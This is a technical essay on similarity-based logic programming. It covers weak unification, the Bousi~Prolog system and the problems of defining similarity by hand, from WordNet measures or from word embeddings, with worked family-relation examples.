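People's judgements of similarity are often not transitive. *Fuzzy Logic Programming based on Weak Unification* (Julián-Iranzo, 2024), a talk on two decades of this work, gives the example of age. Someone may score "young" and "middle" at 0.38, "middle" and "old" at 0.53, and "young" and "old" at 0. Min-transitivity would require the last score to be at least 0.38. It seems more sensible to keep the scores and use a proximity relation, which need not be transitive.

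Sessa's algorithm can then miss valid answers. Julián-Iranzo's counterexample uses letters, but it also works with the ages and a threshold of 0.3. Suppose the knowledge base contains only the fact sameAge(X, X), and the query is sameAge(young, old). The algorithm sets X = young, compares young with old, and fails, even though X = middle is close enough to both.

A worse problem is that storing a result the program has already proved can let it prove something new and absurd. The question sameAge(middle, middle) follows exactly from the fact, with a score of 1, but once it is stored as a fact of its own, sameAge(young, old) weakly unifies with it, with a score of 0.38. When mathematicians prove a lemma and then use it, they rely on the lemma not changing what can be proved, and it is hard to call a system without that property a logic.

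Julián-Iranzo and his colleagues restored it by changing what counts as a match. They first group the symbols into blocks, the largest possible sets in which every pair reaches the threshold. Here the blocks are {young, middle} and {middle, old}. A symbol may belong to several blocks, but the program must assign it to the same one throughout a proof. When the program compares sameAge(middle, middle) with sameAge(young, old), matching the first arguments assigns "middle" to the block with "young". Matching the second arguments would require "middle" to be in the block with "old", so the match fails, and the stored fact no longer adds anything. Finding all the blocks amounts to finding every maximal clique in a graph, which is hard in general, but the program does it only once, before any proof starts.

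### What the theorems guarantee

Robinson's guarantee of a most general solution has a graded counterpart for weak unification. Dundua and Kutsia prove it for a more general setting that includes ordinary atoms, given a similarity relation under the minimum:

- **Soundness.** If the algorithm returns a substitution with score s, then s is at least λ, and the two expressions have exactly that similarity after the substitution.
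- **Completeness.** If any substitution makes the two expressions similar to a degree of at least λ, the algorithm finds one that is at least as general, up to similarity, and scores at least as high.

Whole programs need their own theorem because a proof also involves rules. Julián-Iranzo and Rubio-Manzano (2017) supply one in *A sound and complete semantics for a similarity-based logic programming language*. Small extensions of the language can break the guarantee. For example, some systems let the programmer attach a weight to a rule to mark it as less than fully reliable. *A Transformation-based Implementation for CLP with Qualification and Proximity* (2010) reports cases in which a prover based on Sessa's algorithm misses valid answers when rules have such weights, even if the table is transitive. In his 2024 talk, Julián-Iranzo still listed soundness and completeness for proximity relations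 with arbitrary t-norms as future work.

All these results are about correctness relative to the table. Suppose someone scores fatherOf and parentOf at 0.7, and motherOf and parentOf at 0.7. Both entries look reasonable. Under the minimum, fatherOf and motherOf must then score at least 0.7, so the question motherOf(abe, homer) matches line 1. The program returns, with a score of 0.7, that Abe is Homer's mother, and this violates no theorem. Exact logic can also derive false conclusions from false premises, but someone can read a false premise and reject it, whereas nobody wrote down the score for fatherOf and motherOf, which follows from the other two.

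### Bousi~Prolog

Several groups built working systems on these ideas. *Similarity-based SLD resolution and its role for web knowledge discovery* (Loia, Senatore and Sessa, 2004) describes SiLog, a Prolog interpreter that looks for approximate answers when exact inference fails. Bousi~Prolog, an extension of Prolog from the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain, is probably the most developed system that uses weak unification in this way. It is still available and has an online version.

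Its users write facts and rules much as in Prolog, and add proximity equations, each of which gives one pair of names a score. Julián-Iranzo and Sáenz-Pérez (2021), in *Implementing WordNet Measures of Lexical Semantic Similarity in a Fuzzy Logic Programming*, illustrate this with the family of Abraham. Their program defines "ancestor" by rules and includes the following equation:

```
ancestor ~ progenitor = 0.9.
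```

Prolog returns no answer to the query progenitor(X, isaac). Bousi~Prolog returns Abraham and Sara, each with a score of 0.9. For Jacob, Isaac's son, it would return his parents and his grandparents, all four with 0.9. The score is assigned to the pair of similar names, so every answer that depends on that pair gets the same score.

Users also choose the threshold and whether the table is transitive, which it is not by default. If they ask for transitivity and name a t-norm, the system fills in the missing scores. For example, if a and b score 0.5 and b and c score 0.4, the minimum t-norm gives a and c a score of 0.4. Users can also choose among three unification algorithms, including Sessa's, which is suitable only for transitive tables, and the version with blocks. The equations have to come from the programmer or from a lexical database such as WordNet.

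Behind the scenes, Bousi~Prolog translates everything into ordinary Prolog. For each rule, it adds a copy for every predicate name that is close enough to the one in the head. From line 3 of the family example it would produce roughly this:

```
grandpaOf(X, Y)  if  fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)     with 0.9
```

This has the same effect as the fourth line that someone could have added by hand to make "grandpa" work, except that one equation covers every rule about grandfathers, in both directions. The translated program grows with the number of close names, since each name needs its own copy of each rule.

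A longer example shows how the scores behave with real choices. Julián Iranzo and Rubio Manzano (2010), in *BOUSI∼PROLOG*, set up a small database of films showing in Los Angeles, with scores for pairs of genres and pairs of neighbourhoods. The user asks for an adventure film in Westwood, with a threshold of 0.5, and gets four suggestions:

| Film | Genre (score with adventure) | Location (score with Westwood) | Result |
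|---|---|---|---|
| Four Feathers | adventure (1) | Beverly Hills (0.9) | 0.9 |
| Rear Window | suspense (0.9) | Westwood (1) | 0.9 |
| Robbery | suspense (0.9) | Santa Monica (0.9) | 0.9 |
| Surf Party | drama (0.6) | Westwood (1) | 0.6 |

*Robbery* has the wrong genre and the wrong location, yet it ties with two films that have only one of these wrong. If the similarities were multiplied, it would score 0.81 and come third. *Star Wars* is an adventure film, but it is showing in Hollywood, whose similarity to Westwood is 0.45, so the threshold excludes it.

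The results are quite reasonable for this purpose, because the user wanted suggestions and would lose little by ignoring a bad one. Neighbourhoods also differ by degrees, so a score for them has a fairly clear meaning. It is less clear what a score of 0.9 means for the claim that Abe is someone's grandfather.

### Recent extensions

Two recent works extend unification with given similarities in different directions. Dundua and Kutsia extend it to higher-order unification, where a variable can stand for a function as well as an individual, so the program may have to find a function F that makes two expressions match. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, so they keep to higher-order patterns, in which an unknown function may only be applied to distinct bound variables (placeholders such as the x in "for every x"). An exact algorithm for these patterns already existed.

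In their main example, the program has to make these two expressions similar for every x and y:

```
f( F(x),         F(y) )
g( a(G(y, x)),   b(G(x, y)) )
```

The unknowns are F and G. The table gives f and g a similarity of 0.8, and a and b a similarity of 0.6. F has to produce something that begins with a in one place and with b in the other, which no function can do exactly. The algorithm lets F produce a in both places, which leaves a mismatch with b. The solution scores 0.6, the smaller of the two similarities, and no other solution scores higher. At a threshold of 0.7, the algorithm reports failure. The work is purely theoretical so far, and the algorithm takes the table and the threshold as inputs.

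Milanese and Pasi (2026), in *Similarity-based OSF Logic for Flexible SPARQL Query Answering*, bring similarity to existing databases. SPARQL is the standard language for querying knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Their program, fosf, rewrites a query before an ordinary SPARQL engine runs it. It uses a hierarchy of classes and a table of similarities between them:

```
professor < researcher, lecturer
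teacher ~ lecturer = 0.5
```

The first line means that every professor is both a researcher and a lecturer. The example query is for people who teach and do research at the same institution. Other declarations restrict teaching to teachers and research to researchers, so any answer must be both. The hierarchy has no class below both teacher and researcher, so fosf treats the two as having no members in common. Without the similarity table, it would reject the query as inconsistent. With the table, a professor counts as a teacher with a score of 0.5, because professors are lecturers and lecturers resemble teachers. fosf then rewrites the query as one for professors who teach and do research at the same university.

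This design handles one-way relations better than a symmetric table does. The hierarchy records that professors are lecturers without implying the reverse, and the combined score keeps that direction, so a professor counts as a teacher to degree 0.5 but a teacher does not count as a professor. The example may not have needed similarity at all, since someone could have declared that professors are teachers, or that teachers and researchers may overlap. Milanese and Pasi plan to support the second kind of declaration. They present fosf as a working prototype with an online demonstration, and do not measure how often the rewritten queries return what users wanted. A person entered the 0.5 score by hand, but they plan to support automatic estimates as well, using techniques such as vector embeddings.

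## Why similarity is hard to define by hand

Maene and De Raedt point out that systems such as Bousi~Prolog typically leave the similarity function to the user. Instead of entering a score for each pair of names, the user can choose a formula that computes scores from existing information, such as the names' spelling or their places in a dictionary. This saves most of the typing, but each formula's scores only partly reflect whether one name may replace the other in a proof.

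### Comparing the spelling

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Turning "father" into "mother" takes two replacements, so the distance is 2. To get a score from 0 to 1, we can divide the distance d by the length of the longer name and subtract the result from 1:

$$s(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

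For the six test pairs, this gives:

| Names | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| fatherOf, motherOf | 2 | 0.75 |
| grandfatherOf, grandpaOf | 5 | 0.62 |
| fatherOf, parentOf | 5 | 0.38 |
| parentOf, childOf | 6 | 0.25 |
| abe, abraham_simpson | 13 | 0.13 |
| bart, lisa | 4 | 0 |

A pair that should never match has the highest similarity score. A threshold of 0.6 recovers the two grandpaOf matches, but it also matches fathers with mothers and mothers with fathers. This still leaves five mistakes in twelve, the same as exact matching, and no other threshold does better.

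Edit distance is more useful for catching typing errors, but it can't distinguish a typo from a different word. The misspelling "grandfahterOf" and the different word "grandmotherOf" are both two edits from "grandfatherOf", so both score 0.85.

### Distance in a word hierarchy

WordNet, a hand-built electronic dictionary of English, groups synonyms into entries and links each entry to a more general one. Wu and Palmer (1994), in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, proposed a score for hierarchies of this kind. Let c be the most specific entry that lies above both a and b (or is one of them). Then

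$$s(a, b) = \frac{2 N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + 2 N_3}$$

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of links from a and b up to c, and N₃ is the number of links from c up to the top. (Wu and Palmer counted nodes, but later authors usually count links.) *Ontology-Based Quality Evaluation of Value Generalization Hierarchies for Data Anonymization* (2015) gives the example of "car" and "compact car". The shared entry is "car" itself, two links below the top, so the score is 4 / (0 + 1 + 4) = 0.8.

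The family words fit into a small hierarchy of the same kind:

```
person
    relative
        parent
            father
            mother
        grandparent
            grandfather, grandpa
        child
```

| Names | Score | Score with six more levels above "person" |
|---|---|---|
| grandfather, grandpa | 1 | 1 |
| father, parent | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| father, mother | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| parent, child | 0.50 | 0.88 |

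The middle column clearly improves on spelling. With a threshold of 0.75, a program would make three mistakes in twelve. It would use a parentOf fact to answer a fatherOf question, and it would miss both matches between abe and abraham_simpson because neither name is in a dictionary of common words.

The right-hand column shows how easily levels above "person" can change the result. A general dictionary has several, such as "living thing" and "object", and they raise the score of every pair of words below them unless it is already 1. The same threshold then accepts all four pairs, for a total of seven mistakes, although the family words and the links between them have not changed.

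Many predicates in a knowledge base are verbs, such as "employs" or "breaks", and these fit a hierarchy less well than nouns do. Wu and Palmer observe that one verb often belongs to several domains of meaning at once. For example, "hit" involves motion, force and contact. They therefore placed each verb in several hierarchies and added up the scores, using weights for the domains that someone has to choose. *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (2024) still uses the Wu-Palmer score, partly because it is easy to implement, but reports that WordNet's structure makes the score inaccurate for words other than nouns.

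### Information content

Counting links assumes that every link covers the same distance. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 1999) gives two counterexamples from WordNet. Rabbit ears are one link below television antennas, and phytoplankton is one link below living things.

Resnik's alternative replaces the links with word frequencies. It counts each noun in a million words of American text towards its own entry and all the entries above it. This gives every entry c a probability p(c) and an information content I(c) = −log p(c). Rare, specific entries have high information content, and the top entry has none. The similarity of two words is the information content of the most informative entry above both. "Doctor" and "nurse" share the entry for health professionals, which scores 8.8. If "nurse" means a nanny, the most informative shared entry is "person", which scores 2.0.

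This gives an odd result for the family. Suppose that one noun in 64 refers to a parent, one in 256 to a father and one in 256 to a mother. With logarithms to base 2, the information content is 6 for parent and 8 each for father and mother. Two later measures use the same quantities. Dekang Lin's divides twice the shared information by the total, 2I(c) / (I(a) + I(b)), and Jay Jiang and David Conrath's is a distance, I(a) + I(b) − 2I(c).

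| Names | Resnik | Lin | Jiang-Conrath distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent, parent | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| father, parent | 6 | 0.86 | 2 |
| father, mother | 6 | 0.75 | 4 |

By Resnik's measure, a father is as similar to a mother as a parent is to a parent, because "parent" is the shared entry in every row. The other two measures correctly score the identical pair higher. All three measures are symmetric, so they can't represent the pair whose similarity holds in only one direction.

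Words with several meanings cause further problems. Resnik takes the highest similarity score over all the meanings of both words, which works for "doctor" and "nurse". But it makes "tobacco" more similar to "horse" (8.26) than to "alcohol" (7.63), because "horse" is slang for heroin and WordNet lists both tobacco and heroin as narcotics.

### How the WordNet measures compare

Resnik tested the measure on 28 pairs of nouns that people had rated for similarity of meaning. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for counting links and 0.90 for a typical person. Budanitsky and Hirst (2006), in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, ran a larger comparison of five measures. Three were by Resnik, by Lin, and by Jiang and Conrath. The fourth, by Leacock and Chodorow, scales the number of links by the depth of the hierarchy. The fifth, by Hirst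 and St-Onge, also follows other links, such as those from a whole to its parts.

They compared the measures with the ratings that 51 people had given 65 pairs of nouns, and then tried them in a program that looks for misspellings that happen to be real words. They took 481 articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and replaced one word in 200 with a similarly spelled one, such as "cage" for "case". This put 1,408 errors among 107,233 words. The program marked a word as suspect if it was unrelated to every word nearby, and then raised an alarm if a similarly spelled word would have been related. The table shows the results when "nearby" meant the same paragraph.

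| Measure | Correlation with people | Alarms that were real errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leacock-Chodorow | 0.84 | 11% | 61% |
| Lin | 0.82 | 13% | 51% |
| Hirst-St-Onge | 0.79 | 11% | 29% |
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.78 | 18% | 50% |
| Resnik | 0.78 | 9% | 56% |

All five measures did far better than chance, which would make about 1 percent of alarms correct. Jiang and Conrath's measure was the best at finding errors, while Resnik's raised twice as many false alarms for each real error it found. But Jiang and Conrath's agreed with human ratings no better than Resnik's, and the differences in correlation were too small to be statistically significant. A measure can therefore do as well as its rivals on a general test and still be much worse at a particular task.

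Neither test is quite the one a prover needs. To find a misspelling, a program needs to know that "court" and "case" are related, and no prover should treat those as the same. Some of the individual scores bear more directly on matching:

| Words | People (0 to 4) | Lin (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| boy, lad | 3.82 | 0.72 |
| furnace, stove | 3.11 | 0.13 |
| magician, oracle | 1.82 | 0.96 |

A similarity threshold low enough to match "boy" with "lad" also matches "magician" with "oracle". "Boy" and "lad" score low because WordNet lists a lad as a kind of boy instead of putting the two words in one entry. WordNet's compilers made a reasonable decision about English, but they did not make it with similarity thresholds in mind.

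### Shared words and WHIRL

WordNet is little help with the names of companies, films and people, which make up most of the constants in many databases. Cohen (1998), in *Integration of Heterogeneous Databases Without Common Domains*, compares such names by the words they share. The paper's query language, WHIRL, can join two tables on names that are similar but not identical.

WHIRL turns each name into a vector with one entry per word. For a word that occurs once in the name, the entry is the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of names in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The similarity of two names is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If 500 of 1,000 company names contain "Inc", 50 contain "Technologies", 20 contain "Acme" and 2 contain "Lucent", the entries for these words are 0.7, 3.0, 3.9 and 6.2, using natural logarithms. "Lucent Inc" and "Lucent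 Technologies" score 0.90 because they share a rare word, whereas "Lucent Inc" and "Acme Inc" score 0.02.

This formula gives all six test pairs a score of 0, as exact matching does. If a program splits the predicates into words, the only word that any pair shares is "of", which has a weight of log 1 = 0 because every predicate contains it. The names abe and abraham_simpson share no words.

WHIRL did well on longer names. In one experiment, it joined a list of film reviews with a list of cinema showings by title. Cohen used a hand-written routine for standardising film titles to decide which pairs were correct, and WHIRL's ranking agreed with it perfectly. In another, it joined two lists of companies, and Cohen checked the matches against the companies' web addresses. Of the 100 best matches, 13 had addresses that disagreed. Cohen checked these by hand and found that the address was misleading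 in 11 cases, WHIRL was wrong in one, and one was unclear. For those lists, matching names by weighted words seems to have been more reliable than matching addresses exactly.

Part of this success comes from WHIRL returning only the best few answers, in order, and leaving the judgement to the user. It does this because many pairs that score above zero are not matches. The two company lists had 1,163 and 976 names and only about 112 companies in common, but more than 314,000 pairs scored above zero, and over 19,000 still did without very common words such as "Inc". A prover that uses a match in the middle of a proof has no user to judge it. *Text Joins in an RDBMS for Web Data Integration* later adapted WHIRL's cosine measure to run inside an ordinary database system.

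### Similar in what respect?

Better formulas might remove some of these errors, but they would not resolve Cohen's question of when "MIT" and "MIT Media Lab" should count as the same. The answer can depend on the purpose of the query. Someone who wants to know which university employs a researcher would accept the match, but someone addressing a parcel would not.

Case-based reasoning makes this choice explicit. A case-based program solves a new problem by finding the most similar one it has stored and adapting the old solution. It usually describes each case by a list of features, gives each feature i a weight w, and computes

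$$s(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, s_i(a, b)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where sᵢ is the similarity of the two cases on feature i alone. To compare family relations like this, we could use the sex of the older relative, with weight w, and the number of generations between the two people, with weight 1 − w. Fathers and mothers agree only on the generation, so they score 1 − w. Fathers and grandfathers agree only on sex, so they score w. A geneticist tracing the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, would want a high w and find fathers more like grandfathers. Someone estimating people's ages would want a low one and find them more like mothers. Both would be right, and no fact about families could settle which weight is correct in general.

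The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is uninformative unless we specify in what respect. At an airport, a bystander might compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner, and each would group the luggage differently.

Counting all the properties that two things share doesn't measure how similar they are. Suppose that the world contains only Abe, Homer and Bart, and that belonging to any set of them counts as a property. Abe and Homer share exactly two properties, {Abe, Homer} and {Abe, Homer, Bart}, and each of the other pairs also shares exactly two. In a world of n things, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, which makes everything equally similar to everything else. Goodman would agree that most of these sets are not properties that anyone cares about,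 but then similarity depends entirely on which properties are selected as important, and that selection varies with the person and the purpose.

Amos Tversky gave psychologists a formula with room for such variation in *Features of Similarity* (1977). If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, then

$$s(a, b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here f measures how much a set of features matters, θ is the weight for the features that a and b share, α for those that only a has, and β for those that only b has. If α and β differ, s(a, b) can differ from s(b, a).

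Tversky found this asymmetry in people. He paired a prominent country with a less prominent one in 21 ways and asked 69 people which of two sentences they preferred. Given North Korea and China, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. For every pair, most people preferred the sentence with the less prominent country first. Other groups rated the countries' similarity from 1 to 20, and their ratings were also higher on average when the less prominent country came first. Tversky proposed that people give more weight to the features of the thing they are describing, so α is larger than β, and that they know fewer distinctive features of North Korea than of China.

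A one-way relation such as father and parent needs this kind of formula with the weights reversed. Suppose a is the name in a fact and b is the name in the question. A father has every feature of a parent and is also male. For a fatherOf fact to answer a parentOf question without penalty, the fact's extra features must not count, so α must be 0. To prevent a parentOf fact from answering a fatherOf question, missing features must count heavily, so β must be large. Even if someone could collect enough human judgements of similarity, they would therefore be a poor guide to the direction of an inference.

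Tversky also showed that the score of a pair depends on what else is present. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria:

| Choices | Answers |
|---|---|
| Sweden, Poland, Hungary | Sweden 49%, Poland 15%, Hungary 36% |
| Sweden, Norway, Hungary | Sweden 14%, Norway 26%, Hungary 60% |

When people chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of Sweden, Hungary and Poland, they favored Sweden over Hungary. Replacing Poland with Norway reversed that order. With two communist countries in the list, people grouped Austria with Sweden by politics, but with two Scandinavian countries, they grouped it with Hungary by geography. A table with one fixed similarity score for each pair of countries can't reproduce both results.

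Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner (one of the builders of the Structure-Mapping Engine) defended similarity in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). They accepted that a claim of similarity must specify the respects in which things are similar, but argued that comparing two things systematically determines many of those respects. In one demonstration, people saw a drawing that could be interpreted as having three or four prongs. Those who compared it with a three-pronged drawing tended to mention three prongs as a common feature, and those who compared it with a four-pronged one tended to mention four. On this view, people line up the parts of two descriptions, and the alignment determines which features matter. Similarity can therefore change with the comparison without being arbitrary, and psychologists can study the process that produces it.

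This answers Goodman well for human comparison, but it is less useful for a prover. People compare things by aligning rich descriptions of them, while a weak unifier has only two symbol names and a similarity score. Even a perfect model of human comparison would use the two things being compared to determine the respects in which they should be similar, whereas in a proof the rule has to determine them.

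### One score for every rule

Here are two rules that both depend on fatherOf, and one fact:

```
mayCollectFromSchool(X, Y)  if  fatherOf(X, Y)
passedGenesTo(X, Y)         if  fatherOf(X, Y)
stepfatherOf(carl, dana)
```

If the school lets stepfathers collect children, stepfatherOf can stand in for fatherOf in the first rule but not in the second. Weak unification has a single score for the pair. If that score reaches the threshold, the program proves that Carl passed his genes to Dana, and if it doesn't, the program can't prove that Carl may collect her from school. No score gets both rules right, and learning the score doesn't help as long as each pair has only one.

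The ordinary rule "mayCollectFromSchool(X, Y) if stepfatherOf(X, Y)" would solve this by applying the knowledge only where it is true. Alternatively, the program could keep a separate similarity score for each condition of each rule. The similarities would then be correct, but there would be far more of them.

### Counting the pairs

A set of n symbols has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 predicates need 499,500 judgements. At ten seconds each, that is almost 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks. If the scores can differ by direction, as they should for father and parent, the number doubles to 999,000. If the scores also depend on the rule, a rule with two conditions has two places where any of the 999 other predicates might stand in, so 500 such rules need another 999,000 judgements. Constants, which usually outnumber predicates, need their own judgements as well.

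These totals overstate the work in practice, because nearly all pairs are plainly unrelated and nobody has to enter them. But somebody still has to find the related pairs, and lists of synonyms failed at that task. Somebody also has to keep the scores consistent. Under min-transitivity, the scores among any three symbols constrain one another, and 1,000 symbols form about 166 million groups of three. A program can check every group, but it can't decide which of three conflicting scores to change. Somebody must also compare each new predicate with the 1,000 existing ones.

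### Where hand-made measures work

Most of these difficulties shrink in a narrow domain with a stable vocabulary and one purpose. Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) is a hierarchy of terms that librarians use to index medical articles. In 1989, when it had about 15,000 terms on nine levels, Roy Rada and colleagues measured the distance between two terms by counting the links between them. According to Budanitsky and Hirst, this worked surprisingly well for retrieving articles, in part because a specialised hierarchy is fairly even, so each link represents roughly the same difference in meaning. Every comparison also served the same purpose, finding articles on a topic, and experts already maintained the terms for indexing.

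Wu and Palmer give a second example, which also shows the work involved. They wanted to translate English verbs such as "break" into Chinese, which has no general verb for breaking and uses different expressions for breaking a vase and breaking a stick. A commercial program with a fixed list of 13 translations translated only 30 of 157 sentences correctly. One of the researchers needed 68 different expressions for the same sentences, so a longer list would have been a poor remedy. Their own program, UNICON, covered 21 English verbs. When no Chinese verb had exactly the right meaning, it chose the one with the highest similarity score.

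On 154 test sentences about concrete objects, UNICON chose the right verb 58 percent of the time. Many nouns in the sentences were missing from its hierarchy. After Wu and Palmer added them by hand, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. On 116 harder sentences, with abstract objects and metaphors, the same work raised its accuracy from 31 to 75 percent, and looser matching raised it to 89 percent. A hand-made measure can therefore be very accurate, but most of the gain came from adding the words used in those sentences, and a new text would contain more missing words.

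## What closeness between embeddings measures

The case for learned similarity depends on embeddings placing terms with the same meaning closest together. An embedding usually starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it only to improve performance on some task, such as predicting nearby words or guessing missing facts. Two terms end up close if they play similar roles in the task, so what closeness measures depends on the task.

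### Words in the same contexts

Most word embeddings come from predicting which words occur near each other. The best-known program for this is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. As Hill, Reichart and Korhonen explain in *SimLex-999* (2014), it gives each word w two vectors, a target vector **w** and a context vector **ŵ**, and computes the probability of finding word c near word w as

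$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{\hat{\mathbf{c}} \cdot \mathbf{w}}}{\sum_v e^{\hat{\mathbf{v}} \cdot \mathbf{w}}}$$

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The program moves through a text one word at a time. At each word it picks a random window size up to a maximum, takes the other words inside the window as the context, and adjusts the vectors slightly to make those context words more probable.

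Training on the sentence "her father drove Bart to school" moves the vector for "father" towards the context vectors for "drove" and "school". "Grandpa" and "grandfather" end up close because they occur in similar sentences. "Father" and "mother" end up close for the same reason, even though they don't mean the same thing.

### Symbols in the same facts

A program can also learn embeddings from a knowledge base, without any text. The usual task is link prediction, which means guessing which facts are missing. Rocktäschel and Riedel compared their prover with a link predictor called ComplEx, which Théo Trouillon and colleagues introduced in 2016. ComplEx gives every predicate and constant a vector of complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1) and scores a possible fact r(s, o) as

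$$\phi(r, s, o) = \mathrm{Re}\left(\sum_k r_k \, s_k \, \overline{o_k}\right)$$

The bar changes a + bi to a − bi, and Re keeps only the part without i. Training raises the scores of facts in the knowledge base and lowers the scores of made-up ones, created by replacing one individual in a real fact with a random one.

Because of the bar, the score depends on the order of the arguments. Suppose each vector has a single entry, with homer = 1, bart = i and parentOf = i. Then parentOf(homer, bart) scores i × 1 × (−i) = 1, and parentOf(bart, homer) scores i × i × 1 = −1. If childOf = −i, then childOf(bart, homer) also scores 1. ComplEx can therefore represent parentOf and childOf as inverses, which no table of similarities between names could do.

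Predicates with the same facts get similar vectors. If we hold the vectors of the individuals fixed, the best vector for a predicate depends only on the facts that use it and the random false facts used in training. So if grandfatherOf and grandpaOf hold between the same people, training pushes their vectors toward the same point. *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (Rocktäschel, 2017) gives this pair as an example of what a program could learn from a large knowledge base.

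Learning from shared facts would not work for the small family knowledge base, though. The name grandpaOf occurs in none of its lines, so training would leave its vector roughly where it started. Learning also adds nothing when every fact appears under both names, because exact matching already finds them all. It helps when two names share enough facts to bring their vectors together and each also has facts that the other lacks.

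### Texts that someone has paired

To embed whole sentences or passages, researchers train a neural network, the encoder, on pairs of texts that belong together. These may be two paraphrases, or a search query and a page that answers it. A common training loss, InfoNCE, compares the similarity of a text q and its partner d⁺ with the similarity of q and every other text d in the batch:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q, d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_d e^{\mathrm{sim}(q, d)/\tau}}$$

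Here sim is usually cosine similarity, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. If the right partner scores 0.8 and a single wrong text scores 0.6, the fraction is 0.55 for τ = 1 but 0.98 for τ = 0.05. The denominator includes the right partner as well as the wrong texts, so the fraction is always below 1.

This loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.1 to every similarity would leave it unchanged. Training therefore teaches the encoder to rank texts by how close they are to another text, but doesn't determine a value above which two texts mean the same thing. A prover that uses a threshold has to get that value from somewhere else.

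What closeness measures also depends on the pairs used in training. Training on paraphrases rewards sameness of meaning, while training on search pairs rewards relevance, which is looser because a question and its answer rarely mean the same thing.

### Five relations and the six test pairs

Closeness can reflect at least five relations. Two terms can have the same meaning, be merely related (like "coffee" and "cup"), be opposites, or name the same individual, or one can entail the other but not the reverse. The table shows what we should expect for the six test pairs.

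| Names | Relation | Close by shared contexts? | Close by shared facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandfatherOf, grandpaOf | Same meaning | Yes | Yes, if they have enough facts in common |
| fatherOf, parentOf | Entailment | Yes | Partly, since every father is a parent |
| fatherOf, motherOf | Opposition | Yes | No, since nobody is both to the same child |
| parentOf, childOf | Opposition (inverse) | Yes | No, since the people change places |
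| abe, abraham_simpson | Same individual | Yes, if texts use both names | Yes, if they have enough facts in common |
| bart, lisa | Relatedness | Yes | Yes |

A program that relied on shared contexts might well accept all twelve possible matches, and seven would be mistakes. With shared facts, it would make at least three mistakes, as many as with the small word hierarchy. It would match Bart with Lisa in both directions, and it would get one direction of fatherOf and parentOf wrong whatever the threshold.

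For link prediction, the embeddings of Bart and Lisa should be close. Rocktäschel and Riedel use Lisa and her sister Maggie to explain why embeddings are useful. If the sisters' vectors are similar, similar relations probably hold for both, such as living in the same city or having the same parents. This is a sensible way to guess a missing address, but a proof has to treat them as different people.

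### Similarity and relatedness in SimLex-999

Psychologists and linguists had long distinguished similarity from relatedness, but popular tests of word embeddings did not. In WordSim-353, one such test, people gave "coffee" and "cup" a higher score than "car" and "train", so a program could do well on it by learning which things go together.

Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to test similarity alone. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people had named the first word that came to mind, and added 99 unrelated pairs. Then 500 people rated the pairs, after instructions which explained that "car" and "tyre" are related but not similar. Each person rated 119 pairs, and about 50 people saw each pair. The results separate the two relations clearly:

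| Pair | Rank by association (of 999) | Rank by similarity (of 999) | Similarity (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 12 | 12 | 9.40 |
| attention, awareness | 895 | 58 | 8.73 |
| leave, enter | 89 | 841 | 1.38 |
| smart, dumb | 92 | 947 | 0.60 |

The embeddings of the time matched the human ratings poorly, with rank correlations from 0.098 to 0.414 (word2vec was highest), while the average correlation between two human raters was 0.67. All the neural models did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs. Those pairs covered nearly the full range of similarity, so this is good evidence that relatedness was distorting the models' scores.

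Defining a word's context as the words grammatically linked to it, rather than the words near it, raised the correlation somewhat, with a larger rise on the strongly associated pairs. Hill and colleagues found little support for the popular idea that a smaller context window would also raise it.

The problem with these models came from what they were trained to predict. The models are more than a decade old and outdated, but training newer encoders on search pairs also rewards them for placing related texts together.

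### Opposites

Opposites are a harder case than words that are merely related, because they often fit into exactly the same sentences. In GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "west", "north" and "south", and those of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected such vectors after training, using lists of synonyms and antonyms. With d for the old distance between two words and d′ for the new one (both 1 minus the cosine), their method looks for new vectors that minimise

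$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d') + \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d' + \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d' - d)$$

The first sum pushes the vectors of antonyms apart until they are at right angles. The second pulls synonyms together, and the third keeps originally close words from drifting apart, which preserves the information learned from text. A run took less than two minutes on a laptop.

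The table gives correlations with SimLex-999. Retrofitting is an earlier method that only pulls similar words together, and Paragram is a set of vectors that others had already trained on paraphrases.

| | GloVe | Paragram |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| After retrofitting | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| After counter-fitting | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The best result was close to 0.78, the correlation between an average person's ratings and the combined ratings. Antonyms contributed much of the gain. WordNet's antonyms alone raised GloVe's correlation to 0.52, whereas synonyms from a large paraphrase database raised it only to 0.46.

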